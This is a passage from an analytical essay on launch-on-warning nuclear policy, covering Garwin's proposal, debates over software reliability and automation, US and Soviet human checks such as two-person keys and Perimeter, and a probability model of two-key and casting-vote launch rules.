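The argument has continued since the Cold War. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the option because it creates uncertainty for an attacker. Von Hippel wrote that the posture was still in effect and considered accidental launch its major disadvantage. Costlow (2024), in *A Challenge to Von Hippel's Essay on ICBMs*, replied that von Hippel had made serious errors about policy, strategy and operations.

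### Garwin's fifty missiles

Richard Garwin, a physicist and defence consultant, tried to design a quick launch that would do limited harm if it went wrong. He set out the plan in *Launch Under Attack to Redress Minuteman Vulnerability?*, an article in *International Security* (1979/80) that Borning quotes at length and criticizes.

The United States would switch on Garwin's system only if its submarines had become vulnerable. If several infrared satellites then detected a massive attack, about 50 Minuteman III missiles would take off. Planners would have settled the rest of the decision in advance, so the president or his successor would judge only whether a massive attack was really under way. The missiles would fly unarmed until they received an encrypted command to arm. Garwin also discussed launching them armed, either with a command to disarm them in flight or with no way to stop them.

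To show that the missiles would not fire by accident, Garwin calculated the chance that random electrical noise would match the launch code. He expected less than one stray signal a year, but supposed for the sake of argument that 1,000 arrived every minute. A 20-digit code has 10²⁰ possible values, so the chance of a match in a year is about

P = (1,000 × 525,600) / 10²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²,

or one in 190 billion. Garwin expressed the risk as a loss of less than 0.1 seconds from the average human life. His design required two such codes, which would make an accidental match less likely still.

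Borning accepted the arithmetic "in a narrow sense" but called it very misleading, because it left out everything else that might go wrong. The danger in the false alerts of 1979 and 1980 was that a false display might persuade someone to send a real order. Encryption would not stop such an order, because its code would be genuine.

Borning also objected that Garwin had given up the second kind of sensor. Having several satellites protects against the failure of any one of them, but something that looks like a missile in infrared may mislead them all. In 1975, a bright source over Siberia temporarily blinded an American warning satellite. In Calder's account, which Schaefer repeats, the military readily assumed that the Soviets had used a secret weapon against it, and only later traced the blinding to a burning gas pipeline. Satellites at different angles would help with some of these errors,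 such as those caused by reflected sunlight, but not with a large fire, which is hot from every direction.

Garwin's best safeguard was to launch the missiles unarmed. The president could wait for radar or the first explosions to confirm the attack, and only then arm them. After a false alarm, the United States would have lost only 50 missiles. But Borning pointed out that the Soviet Union might see the 50 missiles coming and launch its own. Soviet officers would have had no way to know that the warheads were unarmed, and would have had to decide as hurriedly as the Americans had.

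The safeguard also depends on communications surviving. If an attack cut off the president before he could send the command to arm, the missiles would land without exploding, which amounts to a missed launch. The Pentagon's 1981 findings on submarine attacks make this a serious possibility. If the missiles were instead launched armed, and a command to disarm them failed to get through after a false alarm, the result would be a false launch.

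Garwin admitted that some chance of error would remain, but according to Schaefer, he thought the risk worth taking because the policy was morally superior. None of the ICBMs would be aimed at Soviet missiles, so the United States could not use them for a surprise attack on the Soviet force. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), he said retaliating against silos would be pointless anyway, because after striking first the Soviets would have set their remaining missiles to launch under attack, and no American missile could arrive before they launched. Odom's complaint about empty silos therefore applies to the real war plan and not to Garwin's version.

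Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, would not accept the remaining risk. He expected that even improved components might eventually malfunction, and said, "I don't think the fate of the world should depend on computers." Garwin himself considered the system necessary only once the submarines were vulnerable, so his argument gives a country with safe submarines no reason to run the risk.

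### People as the weak link

Scoville worried about faulty machines, but people could also be unreliable. The Defense Department ran a Personnel Reliability Program to remove unsuitable people from nuclear duties. Campbell, a computer scientist, reproduced the program's figures for three years in the mid-1970s.

| Reason for removal | 1975 | 1976 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 1,970 | 1,474 | 1,365 |
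| Physical, mental or character problem, or aberrant behaviour | 1,219 | 1,238 | 1,289 |
| Contempt of the law | 722 | 945 | 885 |
| Negligence or delinquency on duty | 703 | 737 | 825 |
| Serious conviction or court martial | 345 | 388 | 350 |
| Alcohol abuse | 169 | 184 | 286 |
| **Total** | **5,128** | **4,966** | **5,000** |

About 115,000 people had duties closely connected with nuclear weapons, so the program removed more than 4% of them each year. Campbell was surprised that the number was not higher, given the stress, boredom and isolation of the work. He also cited an estimate that human mistakes caused 50 to 70% of all failures of major weapons and space vehicles. Computers do not drink, take drugs or get bored, and he wrote that replacing people with them would "seem highly desirable".

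The figures support automation less than they appear to. They cover only the people the program caught, not those it missed, and they don't show whether anyone it removed had ever misjudged a warning. Only a few of the 115,000 can have been officers who assessed attacks. For most of the others, the usual safeguard was the two-person rule, which did not need a computer.

Campbell himself then argued against relying on computers. People design, program and operate them, so automation moves some human errors to an earlier stage, where an officer on duty cannot see them. It can also remove useful human behaviour that nobody has written down. Campbell's example was SAGE, an early American radar warning system. When operators followed its rulebook to the letter, a small amount of radar jamming paralysed it. They solved the problem through spoken agreements with each other that never appeared in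 official reports. An engineer who automated their work from the rulebook would have brought the problem back.

The film *WarGames* (1983) opens with a surprise drill in which a missile officer refuses to turn his launch key, and officials respond by putting a computer in control of the missiles. A teenager then breaks into the system and sets off a simulated Soviet attack that looks real on the screens. In Campbell's retelling, the officer in charge has five minutes to decide whether to believe it, and at the last second he trusts his own judgement over the computer. Human reluctance is first the reason for automating the launch and later what prevents a war. Both are plausible, because reluctance that might cause a missed launch in a real attack also protects against launching on a false alarm.

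### The circumstances nobody listed

By the mid-1980s, supporters of automation could point to expert systems, programs that reached judgements by applying rules taken from human specialists. One was already helping companies look for mineral deposits. In *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article written with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility, Thompson wrote that planners found these programs attractive because, when a decision was too fast and complicated for a fallible person, they could answer every objection by saying that a computer would make it. New missiles in Europe, eight minutes' flying time from their targets, had increased the pressure to hand decisions to computers.

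Thompson's title refers to the moonrise that set off the false alarm at Thule in 1960. Thompson granted that engineers might build reliable hardware, and even software that did exactly what its specification required, but the specification had to describe in advance every circumstance that could affect the judgement. At Thule, correct software on perfect hardware would still have reported the moon as an attack.

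The same thing happens with ordinary programs. Thompson imagined a billing program with a sensible rule: subtract the units a customer has paid for from the units used, and bill for the difference. If the two are equal, the program correctly applies the rule and sends a bill for £0.00. A mistake like this does little harm, and the designers can correct it once someone complains. After enough complaints, they will have covered most of the situations likely to arise.

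Thompson thought this process would fail for missile warning for two reasons. The program would have to interpret infrared readings and radar signals whose meaning depends on context, and nobody can list every context. The designers also could not learn from their mistakes, because the first serious one might kill everyone who could correct it. Simulated attacks would not solve this, because a simulation contains only what its designers have thought of and so leaves out the same circumstances as the specification. Thompson concluded that nobody could ever build a reliable automatic system for launch on warning.

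This conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If designers cannot foresee everything, a computer will sometimes be wrong, but not necessarily more often than a person. People also fail to foresee things, as the designers did when they forgot the moon. The officers' advantage in 1960 was that they could look for evidence outside the system and use knowledge that nobody had put into it.

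They also had time to check. Thompson wrote that the Canadian air marshal in command took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the Thule warning was false. A submarine missile would have landed before he finished, and an ICBM might have left the president little or no time to decide. Thompson therefore accepted that a system that needs human supervision should not be used where people cannot supervise it effectively. If that is right, a human key does not make launch on warning safe unless the person holding it has time to check the warning.

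### A system that cannot be tested

Borning reached a similar conclusion without claiming to prove that failure was certain. He argued that engineers can trust a complex system only after long testing under the conditions it will have to work in. Routine operation soon exposed the problem with the moon. But a launch system also has to work during a severe crisis, with both sides on high alert, and as far as the public knew, neither country's system had ever been through one. A complete test would require creating many such crises, which would be far too dangerous.

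Even simple faults can go unnoticed until someone uses the equipment. Borning repeats a story from the writer Daniel Ford, who asked the general in charge of NORAD's combat operations to demonstrate the special black telephone for calling the Pentagon's command center. The general picked it up and nothing happened, because he did not know he had to dial 0 for the operator.

Mathematical proof would not replace testing. Computer scientists had begun developing methods to prove that a program meets its specification, but in 1987 these could not handle anything as complicated as the analysis of satellite data. Borning's more basic objection was that such a proof compares two formal descriptions, the specification and the program, so it would not reveal that the specification had left out the moon.

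Engineers could make failures rarer by duplicating components, so that one could take over from another. The McDonnell Douglas analysts who timed the missile crews in the 1970s had used this kind of reasoning when they called the chance of matching false alarms from two different warning systems "infinitesimal". Borning was sceptical of such calculations because supposedly separate systems can fail together. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, a fire in one cable tray disabled many safety systems that were meant to back each other up.

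Duplication can also introduce errors. The first space shuttle had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different program. A correction to an earlier timing error created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would fail to synchronize at startup, and that failure delayed the launch at the last minute. Borning quotes an estimate that 20 to 50% of software corrections introduce a new error. Nuclear launch systems would need frequent changes as each side's weapons changed, so they would rarely stay the same long enough for people to trust them much.

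Some proposed activating launch on warning only in a crisis, as a precaution. Borning took this as an admission that people did not fully trust the warning system. The precaution would also turn on a doubtful system when a mistake was most dangerous.

Borning applied the same objections to military plans for artificial intelligence. In 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, proposed the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million program. One of its projects was a battle management system that would monitor incoming information, suggest courses of action and send out orders. He expected such an expert system to give useful answers only in situations its experts had anticipated. Outside them, it would typically give no sign that it had reached its limits, so an officer might receive a confident answer when he most needed to question it.

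Martin Moore, a software analyst, thought critics were asking for too much testing. In a letter reprinted in the email digest *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems* (Neumann, 1985), he pointed out that nobody could fully test the existing early-warning software either. He had written most of the central software for a system at Cape Canaveral that destroyed rockets when they went off course. If the system failed to destroy one, thousands of people could die, and a false command could destroy a space shuttle. He judged the risk acceptably low, although a full test would have meant blowing up a missile for practice.

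Moore's comparison is limited because his software could track real rocket launches from Cape Canaveral even when it had nothing to destroy, whereas the missile warning system had never had a real attack to detect. He expected that sooner or later some system would receive "life-and-death authority over the entire planet", perhaps for launch on warning. His main concern was that if the best engineers refused to work on it, less able ones would build it.

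### McCarthy and Parnas

The sharpest exchange about what programmers could claim to know took place in August 1985, over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. Its software would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch. David Parnas, a software engineer, had resigned from the Pentagon panel on computing for the project and was arguing publicly that nobody could trust the software.

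John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, objected to critics who said the task was impossible "for fundamental computer science reasons". In messages that Neumann reprinted, he wrote that no accepted principle of computer science showed that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. He argued that nobody could say how hard the project's programs would be to write, because its physical design did not yet exist, and that new methods of simulation and proof might help. McCarthy said he hoped the defence would work but took no position on whether it could. He suspected its critics were using the authority of their profession to support a political view. He also admitted that he did not know the literature on software engineering.

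Parnas replied that McCarthy was criticizing a paper he had not read. Parnas had claimed only that people could not know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. He called this "much weaker" than claiming that the program could not be written.

His theoretical reason was that software does not behave like a continuous mathematical function. An engineer who tests a bridge with loads of ten and twelve tonnes can be fairly sure how it will behave under eleven, because small changes in the load have small effects. In a program, a tiny change in the input may cause the computer to execute a completely different sequence of instructions. Successful tests are therefore much weaker evidence about the cases between them, and a large program has too many cases to test them all.

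McCarthy was right that nobody had proved the software impossible. His objection counts more against Thompson, who said that no reliable system could ever be built, than against Parnas. Even if a program were free of serious errors, a president deciding whether to rely on it would still need some way to find that out. Peter Karp, who also wrote to McCarthy, thought programmers' opinions mattered here because, although they could not prove the point, they had the experience to judge how likely current methods were to make the software reliable enough.

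Some people at the Pentagon hoped that artificial intelligence would solve the problem. Major Simon Worden, of the missile defence office, said that human programmers could not write the software and that new AI systems would do it. He added that the debugging "would have to be AI too". This would leave Parnas's question unanswered, because someone would still have to know whether the debugging system had worked.

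Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with the panel after Parnas left, found that its members largely agreed with him about existing methods. They accepted that neither present techniques nor a combination of AI, automatic programming and proof would produce the software in the original plan. They hoped instead to change the problem into one they could solve. Horning would not say that every version was impossible, because the answer depended on how much the system had to do and how reliably. But he expected reliability to suffer most, because people are less likely to notice its absence before a system goes into service.

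The need for trust is even greater when a computer helps to decide on a launch. Borning thought a false activation of the missile defence would in itself be less serious than firing a missile by mistake, although it might set off other responses.

### What changes when the computer learns from examples

A 1980s expert system applied rules that people had written, whereas most current AI systems learn patterns from large numbers of examples. This removes part of Thompson's objection, because designers no longer have to write a rule for every circumstance, and a learned model may respond sensibly to something none of them foresaw. Borning's prediction that a system would be useful only in situations its experts had anticipated is therefore no longer strictly true.

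But designers still have to find the examples. They could collect plenty from quiet nights, test launches and false alarms, but none from a full-scale nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Examples of an attack would have to come from simulations, which depend on what the designers expect an enemy to do. A model trained on them might well have classified the false attack of November 1979 as real, because it was a simulation of the attack American planners expected.

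Borning's objection about testing applies however the program was made. Parnas's objection is harder to answer for a learned model, because there is no complete written specification to check it against. Engineers can measure how often the model is wrong on examples kept out of its training. That would be good evidence of how it will perform on an ordinary night, but much weaker evidence for a crisis unlike any in the examples.

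## Human checks in the real American and Soviet launch systems

The launch systems of the 1980s already used second keys, but people held all of them. In the United States, the keys protected against a rogue officer or a forged order, but offered almost no protection against a real order from a president who believed a false warning. Soviet procedure put more weight on waiting for proof of an attack, so its designers had to decide who could order retaliation if the leaders died while waiting.

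### Four keys and one order

Two officers staffed each Minuteman launch control center, a capsule deep underground. When a launch order arrived, they compared its code with one in a sealed packet, which they kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer could open only one lock. If they agreed that the codes matched, each inserted a launch key, and they turned the keys at the same moment. The key slots were too far apart for one person to reach both.

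The missiles still would not launch until a crew at another center had checked the order and turned its own two keys. Each squadron of 50 missiles had five centers, and the remaining crews could delay a launch. On submarines, the captain, the executive officer and the weapons officer also all had to agree that an order was valid.

These rules made it very hard for a few people to start a war on their own. Suppose, with an invented number, that one officer in 1,000 would turn a key without an order, and that officers make up their minds independently. Both members of a given crew would then do so in one case in a million. There are ten ways to choose two crews from five, so the chance that a squadron contains two such crews is about

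P = 10 × (10⁻⁶)² = 10⁻¹¹,

or one in 100 billion. The real chance was higher, because one officer might have persuaded or threatened another, but each extra key still made such a launch much less likely.

The keys do far less if the president has ordered a launch because of a false warning. The order is then genuine, so the codes match at all five centers. Suppose that one officer in 100 would refuse to turn a key. About 2% of crews would fail to act, but the president needs only two crews out of five, so at least four would have to fail before the launch stopped. The chance of that is about

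P = 5 × 0.02⁴ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁷,

or less than one in a million, leaving out whatever a crew could do to delay the others. The spare crews were there so that losing some of the centers in an attack would not prevent a launch. They also meant that a few refusals would not prevent one.

### What a missile crew could know

One night in 1973, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, an emergency message ordered Bruce Blair and the other officer in his Minuteman crew in Montana to get ready to fire. Blair (2020) recalled in *Loose cannons* that they took their keys and codes from the safe, strapped themselves into their chairs and waited for a launch order, which never came. Blair wondered what President Nixon was thinking, but Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence", and Henry Kissinger, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger and two other officials had ordered the worldwide alert without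 him.

According to Blair, a launch order gives the crew the time of launch, the choice of war plan, and the codes to unlock the missiles and authenticate the message, all in about half the length of a tweet. It contains no evidence of an attack. The codes could not prove that the president had sent the order, because the armed forces held them. The president had only a separate code to identify himself to the Pentagon. Blair also knew of an exercise in which the headquarters for strategic forces mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

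Training did not encourage crews to ask questions. A typical officer went through hundreds of mock launches and signed a document promising to carry out a real one. Blair and his crewmate practised launch on warning so often that they knew the procedure by heart. Blair wrote that it turned people into "virtual automatons".

Blair's timeline for a Russian ICBM attack describes the system as of 2020, but its steps follow much the same order as those in Marsh's 1985 model. The timeline shows what each group of people checks.

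| Who | What they check | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Warning teams at NORAD and other command posts | Whether the sensors show a real attack | 3 minutes for a first report, then another look when radar detects the missiles |
| President | Whether to respond, and how | About 6 minutes |
| Pentagon war room | Whether the person giving the order is the president | Half a minute |
| Missile crews | Whether the codes in the order match their own | 2 minutes |

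Only the warning teams examine the evidence directly. The president hears their conclusion in a briefing of about a minute. Everyone who then handles the launch order checks where it came from, so adding more keys at that stage would not make a false warning easier to spot.

The warning teams also had a reason to hurry. Blair wrote that in the two most frightening false alarms, the crews on duty took eight minutes to cancel the alert instead of the required three, and that their superiors fired them on the spot. He gave no source, but if the account is true, the Air Force punished officers for spending longer on the one check that could have exposed a false alarm.

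### Major Hering's question

In late 1973, Major Harold Hering was training as a Minuteman officer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. He had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam and expected a promotion. During a class, he asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

The Air Force took Hering out of training. When he could not get an answer that satisfied him, he asked for other duties, but the Air Force moved to discharge him for failing to show "acceptable qualities of leadership". He appealed, and the Air Force told a board of inquiry that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether it is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board ruled against him, and he left the service in 1975.

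Accounts differ on whether Hering would have obeyed a real order. General Russell Dougherty later said that Hering had always made his promise to turn the key conditional on his own view of whether the order was valid. Hering insisted that he had promised to obey, but said he would have done so with a troubled conscience if he did not know what checks there were on the president. He had assumed that such checks existed and wanted to be told what they were.

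His question was about the president's sanity, but a sane president could also send a mistaken order if a computer showed him a false attack. The crew would see matching codes in both cases.

The Air Force had a reasonable case for not letting crews decide. A crew in a capsule has no satellite or radar data, so an officer who doubted an order would be guessing. If enough officers acted on their guesses, an enemy might also doubt that the United States would retaliate. In *NC3 Decision Making*, a paper on who should have authority over nuclear weapons, the historian Wellerstein (2019) accepts that an officer in a silo should not make this judgement, but asks who should. Defenders of the American system often say that someone in the military would refuse an obviously insane order. Wellerstein replies that if such a veto is desirable, the government should make it formal, because an informal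 one leaves everybody unsure what would happen.

### A second judgement above the crews

A second key can give its holder a real right to refuse. When Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles in 1963, the two countries agreed on dual-key control, so neither could use the weapons without the other's consent. Nobody in Washington had a comparable power over the president, including the defense secretary, although many people assumed he did. Wellerstein reports that William Perry, who held that post in the 1990s, confirmed that a determined president could go around the secretary.

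Several Americans proposed giving Congress the power to block the first use of nuclear weapons. In 1972, Representative Ron Dellums introduced a bill that would have barred the president from using nuclear weapons first without Congress's prior approval. In 1975, Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, proposed requiring the consent of a smaller committee of congressional leaders instead, and he was still arguing for it in the 1980s. The committee would have included the Speaker and the minority leader of the House, both party leaders in the Senate, and the senior member from each party on five committees that dealt with military, foreign and atomic affairs. The president would have needed the consent of a majority, or eight of the 14 members.

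First use was a serious possibility at the time. Blair wrote that the United States would have used nuclear weapons early to blunt a conventional invasion of Western Europe by the Soviet Union and its allies. The president might then have had hours or days to consult the committee, which would have judged whether nuclear war was justified. Key-holders in silos could not make that judgment.

Retaliation is different because a committee is likely to be too slow. American procedure already includes an emergency conference meant to connect the president with about ten senior advisers and commanders. According to Blair, some of them fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Reaching eight members of Congress and getting their agreement within six minutes would be much harder. The Council on Foreign Relations'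 *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* makes a similar distinction today and describes limits on a first strike as possible but reform of retaliation as unlikely.

Stone avoided this problem by not restricting retaliation. But launch on warning is hard to classify as either first use or retaliation. If the warning is false, the launch is the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, although the president who orders it believes he is retaliating. If the rule lets him act on that belief, the committee gives no protection against a false alarm. If the rule requires a nuclear explosion first, it prohibits launch on warning unless the committee can meet in minutes. Wellerstein asks of similar proposals whether a president would need permission to retaliate against a small hostile state that had fired a single missile, and whether it would matter if the missile failed in flight.

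He also worried that merely asking Stone's committee for approval might set off an international crisis. According to a later analysis of the plan, members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president, so some of them might push him towards a launch. Wellerstein also suspected that supporters of such plans did not expect Congress ever to approve first use, in which case the committee would effectively ban it.

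An enemy might also try to stop retaliation by killing someone who had to consent to it. One answer is to let the president decide alone when the others cannot be reached. Three members of the Union of Concerned Scientists later proposed requiring the consent of the next two people in the line of succession, usually the vice president and the Speaker of the House, unless the president could not contact them in a reasonable time. Under a submarine missile attack, or a false warning of one, there might be no time to contact them, and the president would then decide alone in the case where a mistake was most likely.

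*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) distinguishes two risks. The president might start a nuclear war without good cause, or other people might push him into retaliating too quickly. Stone's committee dealt with the first. Blair's evidence for the second included complaints from people who had played the president in exercises that the procedure "jams" them into deciding before they have enough information. Another person with a veto would help only if there were time to use it.

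### If the president died while waiting

Riding out an attack would have given the president more time, but Blair doubted that the president or any civilian successor would survive and still be able to send an order.

Every president from Eisenhower to Reagan, Blair wrote, authorized senior commanders in advance to order a nuclear attack if they could not reach the country's leaders and had confirmed that nuclear weapons had hit the United States, its allies or their forces. Kennedy issued no new instructions but left Eisenhower's in place. The commanders passed the authority down to generals and admirals of about two-star rank. One of these officers was always airborne on Looking Glass, a Strategic Air Command aircraft.

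Under this arrangement, if the president might be dead, a general with a great deal of freedom took his place. A former deputy commander of the Strategic Air Command told Blair that he could have ordered an all-out attack on his own judgement. Since the armed forces already had the codes, a missile crew could not have distinguished his order from the president's. The general might not have survived either, because scientists had predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions could leave the pilot of Looking Glass unable to steer within minutes.

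### How Soviet leaders could wait for proof

The Soviet Union handled the same problem differently, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. A commission that reviewed Soviet strategy in the second half of the 1960s recommended riding out an attack and then retaliating. The government considered launch on warning and rejected it. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no radars abroad to give its leaders early warning of an attack.

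In peacetime, the Soviet equipment that carried launch orders physically could not transmit one. If the warning system reported an attack, an officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call. Podvig believes the call had to include the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and he is almost certain that the general secretary could not order a launch alone. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which switched on the links to the missiles but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders would decide whether to give the launch order only after that confirmation.

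Splitting the decision in two made it less dangerous to act on a doubtful warning. The leaders could respond within minutes by sending the preliminary command, and if no warheads arrived, they had done nothing irrevocable. If Petrov had confirmed the false alarm of September 1983 as a real attack, the procedure would have called for the preliminary command first, not an immediate launch. Podvig also reports that the leaders might not have retaliated even after a single explosion, because they might have taken it for an accident.

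The designers also worried about unauthorized launches. Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed, said they had aimed to make such a launch about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target doesn't show how the system performed.

Blair gives a less reassuring account of the Soviet side, writing that in the early 1980s it acquired satellites comparable to the American ones that had made launch on warning feasible. Podvig agrees that Soviet leaders could technically have launched on warning alone, but he argues that this would have been extremely risky and that the satellites gave them no extra time to decide. He says the military did prepare in the early 1980s to launch faster, while an attack was still under way, but still planned to wait for the first explosions. The fast launch drills that the Pentagon reported fit this plan as well as they fit launch on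 warning. Blair and Podvig therefore disagree more about how the leaders meant to use the equipment than about what it could do, and Podvig gives more evidence about the leaders' intentions.

### Perimeter and the officers in the bunker

If Soviet leaders waited for explosions before ordering a launch, the attack could kill them first. Perimeter was meant to let the surviving missiles launch anyway. Its command missiles, once in the air, could send the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who specialized in military communications, took on the job of perfecting the troubled system in 1984. It entered service in 1985, according to the journalist David Hoffman in West Hawaii Today (2012).

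Podvig lists three conditions that had to hold before a reserve command post could order a launch:

- The leaders had already sent the preliminary command, which gave the post its authority.
- There was confirmation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
- The post had established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

Under the first condition, the reserve post had no authority until the leaders were alarmed enough to grant it, so even a severe sensor failure on an ordinary night could not cause the system to act. American predelegation had conditions much like the other two, but it was a standing arrangement that did not need to be switched on in a crisis.

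Writers disagree about what happened next. In a study of accidental nuclear war, RAND describes the "Dead Hand" as an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. Hoffman calls Perimeter only partly automatic. In his account, a handful of duty officers in deeply buried concrete bunkers might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Podvig says nobody outside knows how much freedom the operators had.

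Some of the confusion comes from the names. Hoffman treats "Dead Hand" as a nickname for Perimeter. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the communication system and "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which the reserve post would send the order automatically once all the conditions held, perhaps with no human involved. Soviet documents show that officials discussed this automatic mode in the 1980s. They considered activating it during high tension and telling the other side that they had done so, presumably to discourage an attack on the leadership. The idea did not win enough support, and Podvig concludes from the same documents that the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

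The evidence for a human decision is good but comes from few sources. Yarynich talked to Hoffman, gave Blair the details that Blair made public in the 1990s, and wrote the 2003 book that Podvig cites for much of the command procedure. Blair, Hoffman and Podvig therefore agree partly because they all drew on Yarynich. Podvig's documents on the automatic mode are the best independent support, and they count against RAND's description of a fully automated system.

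Soviet officials kept Perimeter secret, which Yarynich considered utter stupidity. He told Hoffman that such a system could deter an attack only if the enemy knew about it. Even though it was secret, Perimeter gave Soviet leaders less reason to launch on a warning they could not confirm, if they trusted that someone would retaliate after their deaths.

The officers in the bunker had a different job from a Minuteman crew. If Hoffman is right, they had to judge whether an attack had really happened and whether the leaders were dead, as well as whether they had the authority to act. They would have had to rely on instruments and silent communication lines, which could all mislead them at once. Suppose the leaders had sent the preliminary command during a crisis, and a nuclear weapon then exploded in Moscow by accident. The instruments would register a nuclear explosion, which might also destroy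 the leadership and the General Staff's command post. If it did, all three conditions would be met although nobody had launched an attack. Soviet leaders, had they survived, might have treated a single explosion as an accident, but it is not known whether the officers' instructions allowed them to do the same.

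## The operator's key and the supervisor's casting vote

The keys in the American silos let officers check who had sent an order, but not whether the attack that prompted it was real. In the two-key design, the keys come earlier in the process and represent the computer's and the operator's judgements about the attack. In the human-supervisor version, the supervisor has a casting vote when those judgements differ.

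### A design without an author

A limited search found no text from the 1980s that proposes exactly this arrangement, so it should not be attributed to anyone. It is better understood as a simple model of ideas already under discussion. Computer professionals took up two of these ideas in an email digest around New Year 1986. Neumann (1986), in *RISKS-1.46*, listed the contributions to the digest's first six months. A discussion called "Failure probabilities in decision chains" began on 23 December 1985, and one reply added "independence" to the subject line. "Putting the Man in the Loop" began on 4 January and lasted about two weeks, largely as an argument about missile defence. None of the titles mentions a second key or a casting vote.

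That June, the Arms-Discussion Digest (1986) carried a message from Clifford Johnson, a computer professional who opposed launch on warning. His subject line asked whether the rockets that would broadcast American launch orders were a "fail-safe" version of launch on warning. People were clearly looking for ways to make a quick launch safer, though this approach was different.

The closest parallel is the yes-or-no choice for the president that Schaefer described in 1981. If the missiles could not be launched unless the president said yes, this was a two-key design with the president as the operator and nobody to settle a disagreement.

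The expert systems of the time did not hold a key. Thompson wrote that people used all existing systems of any complexity only as advisers, and filtered their output through human judgement. An officer can ignore an adviser, but not the computer in a two-key design, because its report has a fixed effect on the outcome.

The word "supervisor" could also mislead an engineer of the period. In the National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983), "supervisory control" meant a person overseeing an automatic process, such as a chemical plant, and switching to manual control when necessary. The supervisor in the launch design decides between the machine and another person rather than running the machine himself.

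### How the supervisor settles a disagreement

When the sensors pick up a possible attack, the computer classifies it as an attack or as harmless, and the operator examines the evidence and reaches a separate verdict. The launch goes ahead if both report an attack, and nothing happens if neither does.

If the computer and the operator disagree, the strict two-key rule prevents a launch, while a casting vote lets the supervisor decide. A more cautious version, which can be called the restricted casting vote, brings in the supervisor only when the computer reports an attack and the operator does not. If only the operator reports one, there is no launch.

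| Computer | Operator | Supervisor, if asked | Strict two-key rule | Casting vote | Restricted casting vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | – | Launch | Launch | Launch |
| Attack | No attack | Attack | No launch | Launch | Launch |
| Attack | No attack | No attack | No launch | No launch | No launch |
| No attack | Attack | Attack | No launch | Launch | No launch |
| No attack | Attack | No attack | No launch | No launch | No launch |
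| No attack | No attack | – | No launch | No launch | No launch |

In every row of the casting-vote column, the outcome is whatever at least two of the three judges reported. The design is therefore a two-out-of-three majority vote that skips the supervisor when his answer could not change the result. Despite its name, the casting vote gives him no more power than the computer or the operator, because those two can outvote him without consulting him.

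Under the strict rule, the operator can veto a launch, and so in effect can the computer. A casting vote for the supervisor removes both vetoes. The restricted version removes only the operator's, because a launch still requires the computer to report an attack.

All three designs keep a person in the loop in the strict sense, because every launch needs at least one person to agree. But with a casting vote, that person may be a supervisor overruling an operator who looked at the evidence and found no sign of an attack. Petrov's judgement in September 1983 that the alert was false would have been enough to block a launch under a strict two-key rule, but with a casting vote a superior would have had to choose between him and the computer.

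This model does not include the president. If the result went to him as advice instead of directly to the missiles, a "false launch" in the calculations below would be a false recommendation to launch, which he could reject.

### What independent judges would achieve

It is safer to calculate the error rates than to guess them, because people are bad at estimating the chance that several things will all happen. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people to estimate the probability that three independent events would all occur. That probability can't be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently stayed within that limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the combined probability.

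Suppose that on an occasion when there is no attack, the computer wrongly reports one with probability *c*, the operator with probability *h* and the supervisor with probability *s*. Suppose too that their mistakes are independent. Under the strict two-key rule, a false launch requires the computer and the operator both to be wrong:

P = ch.

With a casting vote, a false launch can also happen when exactly one of them is wrong and the supervisor takes that side:

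P = ch + [c(1 − h) + (1 − c)h]s.

This expands to ch + cs + hs − 2chs. The three letters are interchangeable, so if the errors are independent, the error rate doesn't depend on which judge goes first or which has the casting vote. If all three have the same rate *e*, the formula becomes 3e² − 2e³, which is lower than *e* as long as each judge is wrong less than half the time.

Under the restricted casting vote, the computer must be wrong, and then either the operator agrees or the supervisor overrules the operator:

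P = c[h + (1 − h)s].

Similarly, let *C*, *H* and *S* be the chances that the computer, the operator and the supervisor fail to recognize a real attack. The chance of a missed launch is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − H) under the strict rule and 1 − (1 − C)(1 − HS) under the restricted casting vote. Under the full casting vote, it is the majority formula with these capital letters in place of the lowercase ones.

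The rates in the table are invented. When there is no attack, the computer reports one 1% of the time and each person does so 5% of the time. The computer misses 2% of real attacks and each person misses 20%, on the assumption that people find it harder to believe in a nuclear attack than to dismiss one.

| Rule | False launch, when there is no attack | Missed launch, when the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
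| Computer alone | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Operator alone | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Strict two-key rule | 0.0005 | 0.216 |
| Casting vote | 0.00345 | 0.0464 |
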